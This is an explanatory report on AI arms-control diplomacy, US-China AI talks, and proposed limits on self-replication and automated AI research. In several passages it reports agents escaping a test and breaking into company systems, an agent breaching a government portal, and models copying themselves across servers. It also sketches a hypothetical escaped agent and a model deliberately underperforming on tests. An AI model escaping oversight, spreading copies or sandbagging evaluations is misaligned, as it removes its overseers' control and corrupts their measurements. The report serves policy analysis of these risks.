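Estimates of support for a treaty depend on what people count. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries favour a binding treaty and about a dozen oppose one. During the November conference, it recorded 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating, according to the legal news site Jurist. Fewer are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 such states, 66 of them CCW members. That number had risen from about 40 to over 70 in one week, during the March session, when a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

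### The Seventh Review Conference, draft by draft

Review conferences take place every five years and can decide to negotiate a new protocol. The seventh had three proposals to consider when it opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The table shows them alongside the result, using figures from 日本時事新聞.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
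| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | A document of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) that Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in the dispute over observers. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they still discussed the proposals. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028. On Tuesday, Pakistan warned that the decision would determine whether the convention remained credible.

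The text then shrank over about 36 hours. Løvold (2026) tracks the successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
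| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

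Hardly anyone seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework, and the term was dropped that night. The supporters of a treaty made most of the concessions, and by two in the morning they had given up any promise of a binding result. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

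Reports differ on who was to blame. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while a Swiss report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) singles out the United States among the opponents. Løvold blames both. Because Russia objected to the last drafts, the United States didn't have to show whether it would have blocked them alone. The US working paper suggests it would have blocked a binding protocol, but it might have accepted the word "negotiate" for a document without legal force.

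The members endorsed the experts' September report and gave the group two more years. It has to consider how existing law applies, what would help states to follow it, and whether the law needs developing. The next dates are:

- **1–5 March 2027:** the expert group meets;
- **30 August–3 September 2027:** it meets again;
- **10–12 November 2027:** its chair reports on progress to the annual meeting of CCW members;
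- **2028:** after ten more days of meetings, the group submits its report and recommends whether members should adopt the document as a binding protocol.

The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". It is a small step, because the group previously wrote only the elements of the document and now has to write the document itself. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute described an "empty agreement" in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

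The other deletions probably mattered more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which attracted most attention. Russia could have vetoed the result in 2028 under either verb, because the draft required consensus. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" was worse, because the group can now spend its 20 days explaining existing law and fulfil its mandate without proposing to ban or limit anything. If it wants to recommend a protocol, one member can block the recommendation.

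### Taking the treaty elsewhere

Some supporters of a treaty have lost patience with the Geneva talks. Tegmark asked frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Even before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process.

The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. It has got around a consensus rule before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that needed everyone's agreement. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. The Assembly also launched the talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted that treaty, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined.

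Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. Each effort followed a disappointing CCW review conference. In 1996 CCW members agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them, and Canada responded by inviting states to negotiate a ban. In 2006 the members couldn't agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway started its own talks in February 2007, and states adopted a treaty 15 months later. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons are now in much the same position, but no government has yet taken the lead as Canada and Norway did.

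The great drawback is that major powers would be missing. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster-munition treaties, and in September 2026 Senator Peter Welch was still urging his country and the other major powers to do so (Welch (2026), *Statement on Cluster Munitions*). These treaties can still influence countries outside them. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, although Welch notes that American law forbids the transfer of those that fail more than 1 per cent of the time, and it sent mines in 2024.

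Members can also leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it. A ban on autonomous weapons would put the same countries in a worse position, because Russian drones may already be choosing their own targets. Japan made a similar point about its neighbours in 2024, when it told the UN that rules work only if countries with advanced technology take part.

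A treaty among willing states would do more elsewhere. Many of its likely members buy drones but don't build the software that chooses targets. If 100 countries refused to buy drones that find and attack people without human approval, exporters might add an approval step to keep selling to them. The treaty could also set a definition and a minimum standard that big powers would find embarrassing to ignore. It would not protect soldiers or civilians in a war between countries that hadn't joined. Checking whether members complied would also be difficult, because the forbidden feature may be only software.

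Even a CCW protocol might not bind all the major powers. Consensus can produce a treaty they can accept, but it can't make them ratify it. Russia, for example, could agree to the text in Geneva and then decline to join. The case for waiting until 2028 is therefore that the experts' draft might become useful, and supporters could take it to another forum if the CCW fails again. The case against waiting is that armies are buying these weapons now, and a government that already depends on them will be less willing to give them up.

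### Summits and promises

Governments have found it easier to promise to use military AI responsibly than to agree on a treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the subject. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which included a call for appropriate human involvement in the use of force. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

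The American political declaration on military AI dates from the Hague summit. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. States that endorse it promise to obey the laws of war, train the people who use military AI systems, test the systems for clearly defined uses, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, but the United States dropped that sentence from the final text in November 2023.

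These promises cover much more than autonomous weapons, including software that recommends targets. An army that wants better testing can use the declaration as a checklist without waiting for Russia. But the declaration doesn't prohibit any weapon, and each state judges its own compliance. Few states signed in A Coruña, which also weakens the American argument for a non-binding text. The United States had itself declined to sign a set of voluntary rules nine months before it told the CCW that such rules would be quicker and more practical than a treaty.

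## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI, to open a channel for AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to any limit on autonomous weapons, self-replication or autonomous learning. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary announced a wider promise about military AI, but China didn't mention it in its account of the same meeting.

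### Geneva and the nuclear promise

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry, which include export controls on the best AI chips. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for another meeting.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi reached a much narrower agreement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government included this in its own account of the meeting.

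The promise was easy to make because neither president gave anything up. Both countries already left the decision to use nuclear weapons to their leaders, and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. The promise also covers only that one very rare decision, so nobody had to define an autonomous weapon or make an exception for a ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile. Neither country had to accept inspections.

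The agreement covers only the final decision. Software could still study the radar data, conclude that an attack had begun and recommend a response, and a president with perhaps ten minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, telling the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that humans would stay in control of every action critical to *informing* a decision on nuclear use, as well as to carrying it out. China and Russia did not join that statement.

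The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (December 2025) drew lessons from the UN's first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The resolution, like others from the General Assembly, does not bind the nuclear powers. Some writers doubt that AI adds much to the danger, as the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* suggests. If they are right, Biden and Xi ruled out something that was already unlikely.

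### Washington, September 2026

Government talks on AI resumed slowly under Trump. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, as Lawder reported for Reuters. Bessent expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, but they took about four months to start. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place during a round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

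Adding AI to the trade talks made AI discussions easier to schedule, because the two teams were already meeting. It also means a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about AI accidents.

Trump said AI would be a big topic during Xi's state visit that week, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Both governments had nevertheless published results by 26 September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh of eight items.

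The two governments' texts on AI are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Washington expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China's text calls the talks the AI Dialogue and never uses the new term.

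Exchanging views commits the two countries to very little, and the White House wanted to keep the commitment small. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Xi had sounded more ambitious at the start of the summit, when he wanted AI's development to stay "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Neither government's text on the dialogue includes those words.

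The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua lists it separately from the AI channel, although some incidents would concern both. Lawfare gives the example of an American autonomous system that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell the Chinese military that the machine's actions were unintended. Officials would need to know in advance which channel to use, because they could lose valuable minutes deciding.

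### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the round of AI talks due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the round, and China's public summary did not list Bessent's topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

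Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments may count that as the exchange promised for that month. But neither China's account of the meeting nor Bessent's interview the next day describes a session of the dialogue or names any officials who attended one, so a round with experts and an agenda remains unconfirmed.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump did not explain what they would be. At the same talks he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in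 AI, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. These positions are compatible if by "guardrails" he meant something short of regulation, such as warnings and shared advice on testing.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". The report attributes this statement to Xi alone, though it says "the two sides agreed" on other matters, such as an action plan for the relationship. It doesn't mention military decisions.

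Bessent gave the most specific account, in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and he called this very important (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's account doesn't include this promise, so the evidence for it is Bessent's remarks.

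| Commitment | Where it comes from | Do both governments' accounts include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes |
| An AI dialogue | September 2026 texts | Yes |
| A channel for AI incidents | September 2026 texts | Yes |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | September 2026 announcements | Yes, but the militaries still had to conclude it |
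| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, November 2026 | No |
| AI in general stays under human control | Xi, September and November 2026 | No, only as Xi's own view |
| Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent, November 2026 | No |

The nuclear promise is only a sentence in two summaries, but those summaries match. By contrast, Chinese officials could deny the promise that Bessent described without contradicting Xinhua's report, though governments do sometimes keep unwritten promises.

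### Which weapons would the promise affect?

Bessent described the promise in three ways during the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

Taken literally, the first version would stop a ship's gun from automatically firing at an incoming missile. The US Navy relies on such guns, and Pentagon policy allows other autonomous weapons. On the day of the interview, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a binding protocol on these weapons. The narrower versions are therefore more plausible, and they would still allow most autonomous weapons.

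| Weapon or system | Would the narrower promise limit it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | No | Shooting down a missile is not a major operation |
| Single drone with no operator, like the one in Zaporizhzhia | No | It can kill people, but the attack is small |
| Software that lists 100 targets for an officer to approve in 33 minutes | No | A human is involved, however briefly |
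| 1,000 autonomous drones that a general launches together | Probably not | A human started the operation |
| Two automated drone forces that escalate against each other | Unclear | Each reply may be small, and nobody decides to start a battle |
| Software that orders a large attack by itself | Yes | No human is involved |
| Nuclear launch without a human decision | Yes | The 2024 promise already covers it |

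"Involved" is also much weaker than "control". A general who launches 1,000 drones without knowing how they tell soldiers from farmers is involved, but the drones are not under meaningful human control. The promise would still rule out one very dangerous arrangement, a machine allowed to start a large retaliation while its commanders are asleep. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how even that would work in practice.

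### Self-replication and autonomous learning

Neither self-replicating AI nor autonomous learning appears in the September texts, in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen or in Bessent's public remarks. Testing would be the obvious way to introduce them. Before the May summit, the Carnegie Endowment advised the two governments to begin with how to test models for extreme risks, and such tests could include whether a model can copy itself. Carnegie compared them to crash tests for cars, but noted that a model changes after release as developers update it and users discover new abilities. The comparison would fit even less well if a model could change itself.

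The protocol on non-state actors could also address self-replication, because the models that are easiest to steal or misuse are also the easiest for an agent to copy. A strict protocol would restrict some of China's most successful products, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September dialogue to go further and discuss how fast frontier AI should advance and how humans could keep control of it. The texts that followed addressed neither question. But Bessent left room to add subjects later, since he expected the need for "risk management" in new areas to grow as AI advances.

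### An escaped agent on the other country's servers

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed. Bessent proposed it in Manhattan on 20 September, and the United States kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

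Suppose a research agent at an American company copies itself and the model it runs on to four rented servers near Shanghai, then starts probing other machines in the same data centre. The Chinese operator traces the intrusion to the company and suspects espionage. Without a dedicated channel, the company can email the operator and Washington can call the Chinese embassy, but Chinese officials may already be planning a response by the time the right person reads the message.

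With a working channel, an American official could send an alert within an hour. The official would explain that the agent belongs to a company and that nobody ordered it to leave. The official would also list the four addresses, describe how to recognise the agent's files and ask the operator to disconnect the machines. The Chinese side could then check the story, which would be more believable if they found the agent on exactly those four servers and less believable if they found a fifth copy inside a military network.

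A quick warning could also determine whether the copies spread, because their number falls once people remove them faster than they multiply. But Washington can warn Beijing only if it knows about the escape. Australia did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. A similar delay would make a warning almost useless, even with a good phone line.

Beijing would also have to believe the warning, but a government that had launched a real cyberattack could send the same message. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could then mistake a technical accident for an attack. Bessent showed how little trust there is when he also alleged in his interview that "dangerous" Chinese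 models had played a part in cyberattacks.

The hardest problem may be what to do with the model itself. If the agent took the weights of a closed frontier model with it, American officials who sent the alert would be telling China where to find a copy of one of America's most valuable technologies. The United States would want China to delete the files, but Chinese investigators would have a good reason to keep them as evidence and would be strongly tempted to keep them for other purposes. American officials might therefore stay silent when a warning mattered most, unless the two governments had already agreed on what happens to a captured copy.

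A hotline is poorly suited to settling such questions, because people use it when they are short of time. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue, modelled partly on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Officials could use these meetings to agree on a threshold for sending alerts. Setting it too low would fill the channel with reports of minor misbehaviour by agents, while setting it too high might delay the first alert until after the damage.

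### A useful first step?

Sceptics can point to US restrictions on chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted that human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and he regards America's lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials may think Washington wants their help in making AI safe while trying to keep the best of it from China. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* links chip controls to AI safety talks, as Chinese officials did in Geneva in 2024. Still, Xi called for more cooperation on AI safety when he met Trump, so the dispute has not stopped the talks so far.

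Earlier hotlines have a poor record. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China did not take a call from the US defence secretary. It also cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, including the maritime one that Godek and Elmgren want to copy, because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan. Either side could close a new channel in protest, so it may not be available when they need it.

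But the balloon incident may be a poor guide to AI incidents. Zhao, an expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), said that China prefers private, direct contact when it genuinely fears that a crisis will get worse. The balloon embarrassed China, which had little to learn from the call. If an American agent were loose on Chinese servers, China would need the addresses. The channel looks less reliable when the agent is Chinese, because Beijing would have to volunteer embarrassing news.

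Opinion in Washington on the talks doesn't divide neatly by party. Semafor found in May that even supporters were wary of trusting China, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because they value AI for competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests they start by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive.

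Supporters have the better argument about the channel and the working groups. These require little of either country, and rivals can benefit from them without trusting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their Cold War hotline. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the September summit for this reason, although it produced no major breakthroughs. The sceptics are right about the military promise, which rests on one official's remarks and would affect almost no existing weapons. Trump and Xi can put more in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

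## What limits could be set without halting development?

Governments could restrict all three capabilities and still let companies build more capable models. A ban on unapproved self-copying would not hinder developers much, because few products need it. Self-improvement is harder to limit, because the leading companies use AI in their research every day. The waiting periods that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in November 2026 would delay the most powerful systems by a few months, according to the forecasters who have modelled them.

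### Five kinds of limit

A limit can ban certain uses of a technology without banning the technology itself. Under the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but they can't use laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. For autonomous weapons, it makes more sense to forbid particular attacks than to forbid machines that choose targets, because many armies can already build such machines and ships need them to defend against missiles.

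A ban on a behaviour applies no matter who is using the machine. Many colour photocopiers, for example, are built not to copy banknotes, even if their owner wants them to. Self-copying suits this kind of ban because a firm that uses an AI agent to handle invoices never needs it to copy itself onto a stranger's server. Learning suits it less well because the process that lets a drone adapt to new camouflage may be the same one that leads a drone to start attacking farm trucks.

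A capability threshold imposes requirements only when a test result reaches a set level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Developers of weaker models don't have to do anything, so thresholds place little burden on most of the industry.

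But someone has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked. Another reading was that, to count as Critical, a model would have to find a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI has since concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in a newer model. A threshold that applies when a developer can't rule out an ability will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but it also prevents the developer from avoiding restrictions just because the tests are inconclusive.

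Waiting periods are common outside AI. In the United States, companies that plan a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days, which gives officials time to object. A similar rule could make an AI company wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one.

Finally, a duty to notify others of AI incidents would not prohibit any development. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders. Similar duties for AI are beginning to appear within some countries. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides which incidents it has to report.

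| Capability | Most suitable limits | What would fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on some uses, such as attacks on people, and limits on time and area | A threshold for the ability to choose targets, which old naval guns would already exceed |
| Self-replication | A ban on unapproved copying, a threshold for the ability, and a duty to warn others about escaped copies | A waiting period, because a copy can spread within hours |
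| Learning after release | A threshold for how much a system may change before someone tests it again | A ban on the behaviour, which would also stop spam filters from learning |
| AI that does AI research | A threshold and a waiting period | A ban on the use, because developers already rely on AI for ordinary coding |

### A draft rule on self-replication

Self-replication is the easiest of the three to write a complete rule for, because a copy either works or it doesn't. The draft rule below applies to developers and anyone who runs an AI system. Its numbers are invented.

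| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Nobody may let an AI system start a working copy of itself on a computer that a named person has not approved for that copy. A copy "works" if it can carry on the original's tasks after the original is shut down, even if it uses a different model. |
| Test | Before a developer first uses a model internally, and after every major update, testers tell the model to copy itself in 100 separate attempts. They use a closed network with ordinary defences and a version of the model that does not refuse. |
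| Who runs it | A national testing institute chooses the machines and does not show them to the developer beforehand. |
| Threshold | Five working copies in 100 attempts. |
| Exception | Licensed safety researchers may let systems copy themselves on a fixed number of machines with no internet connection. They must erase every copy afterwards. |
| Duty above the threshold | The developer keeps an up-to-date list of all copies, protects the weights from theft and does not publish them. It practises shutting down every copy every three months and reports any unapproved copy within 24 hours. |
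| Consequence of breach | The regulator suspends the system until it passes an inspection, and can fine the company up to 5 per cent of its yearly revenue. The fine doubles if the company hid the breach. |

A hundred attempts make the test fairly reliable. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would reach the threshold in about 98 per cent of tests, while a model with a true rate of 2 per cent would reach it in only about 5 per cent. The testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because refusals can hide an ability, as they did for GPT-5.4 in Palisade's experiment.

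The rule could still fail in several places, and the word "approved" is the weakest. A customer might accept terms that let an agent run "wherever it needs to", which would make every later copy legal. Approval should therefore specify which machines the agent may run on, or at least set a maximum number of copies and an end date.

The choice of test machines matters as much as the 5 per cent threshold. Both Qwen models, which anyone can download, exceeded 5 per cent on Palisade's easy targets. A developer can't comply with a duty to keep weights unpublished once thousands of people have them. If the institute chose very well-defended machines, a model might be able to spread across ordinary office networks while still scoring below the threshold.

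A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a regulator should do the same. Testing the model alone would miss what other people build with it. After a model passes the test, a hobbyist might give it better tools, a bank account and a list of unprotected servers.

The exception for research would have allowed the worm experiment on 33 isolated machines. It might not have covered Palisade's chain of copies across four countries, which used rented servers and taught governments more about the danger than most laboratory tests. A regulator might want to grant special permits for experiments like Palisade's, but these permits would make the exception wider and easier to abuse.

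The word "let" leaves a gap too. If a thief steals a model and tells it to spread, the developer may not have let it spread. The rule would also have to treat failing to look for unapproved copies as a breach in itself. Even with these changes, it would mainly prevent accidents at companies that have something to lose, and would not stop a criminal who ignores it.

### What companies already promise

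Company policies offer few limits on replication to copy, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened theirs. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had come to think the ability levels it first considered did not justify stronger safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI put replication among the risks it did not understand well enough or could not yet test properly.

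OpenAI's newer framework comes closer to setting a threshold. Its highest level for loss of control covers models that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which a spreading population of copies would need to do. But OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except those for risks from self-improvement.

The promises on automated research are more detailed. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the company sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

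Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 times 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because experiments and chips can also hold progress back.

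*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on its current models. The day before, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the company's research as a whole. A treaty would need to specify whether its threshold applied to individual models or to a company's research as a whole.

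Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to work on security against the most capable attackers, keep records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports with outside review. Under the stricter original policy of 2023, it committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

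Anthropic changed this in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development mainly when it is clearly ahead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or when there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not. If the race is close and nobody is being careful, the policy requires no delay, though Anthropic says it may still choose to delay. Governments could fill this gap by imposing the same duty on every developer.

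OpenAI tracks self-improvement as one of its main risks, but it judges the test results itself. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks but not for self-improvement. It also says that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards a model rated Critical would need. Anthropic (2026) has had trouble with measurement too, writing in February that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

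California, New York and the European Union built on these company policies when they wrote their own rules. If the policies stay vague about self-copying, the laws may be too.

### The proposals to pace the frontier

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, including technical methods and rules. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The software developer Willison gives a later count of 1,324.

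The employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. OpenAI supported their aim as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that AI research might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it.

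They turned to government because a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Each company does better by carrying on, whether or not the other slows down, so both may keep going even if each would prefer that both slowed down. A common rule changes this, provided each company believes the others will follow it.

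In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for further limits. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, but were more capable, could take over a large share of the computers on the internet. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

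The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a dangerous training run as well as a release. States could still pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

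The main limit on self-improvement was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. It could still use its older models for research. The rule would therefore not need to define exactly how much AI help is too much, which is the hardest part of a red line on self-improvement.

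Anthropic also decided on its own to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. It postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security is not good enough by then. No incident prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

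### How much time would waiting buy?

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, tested these measures in its model of how AI research might speed up. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay postponed dangerous capabilities in the model by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

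The waiting periods had a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all office work | 37 days until superintelligence |
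| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

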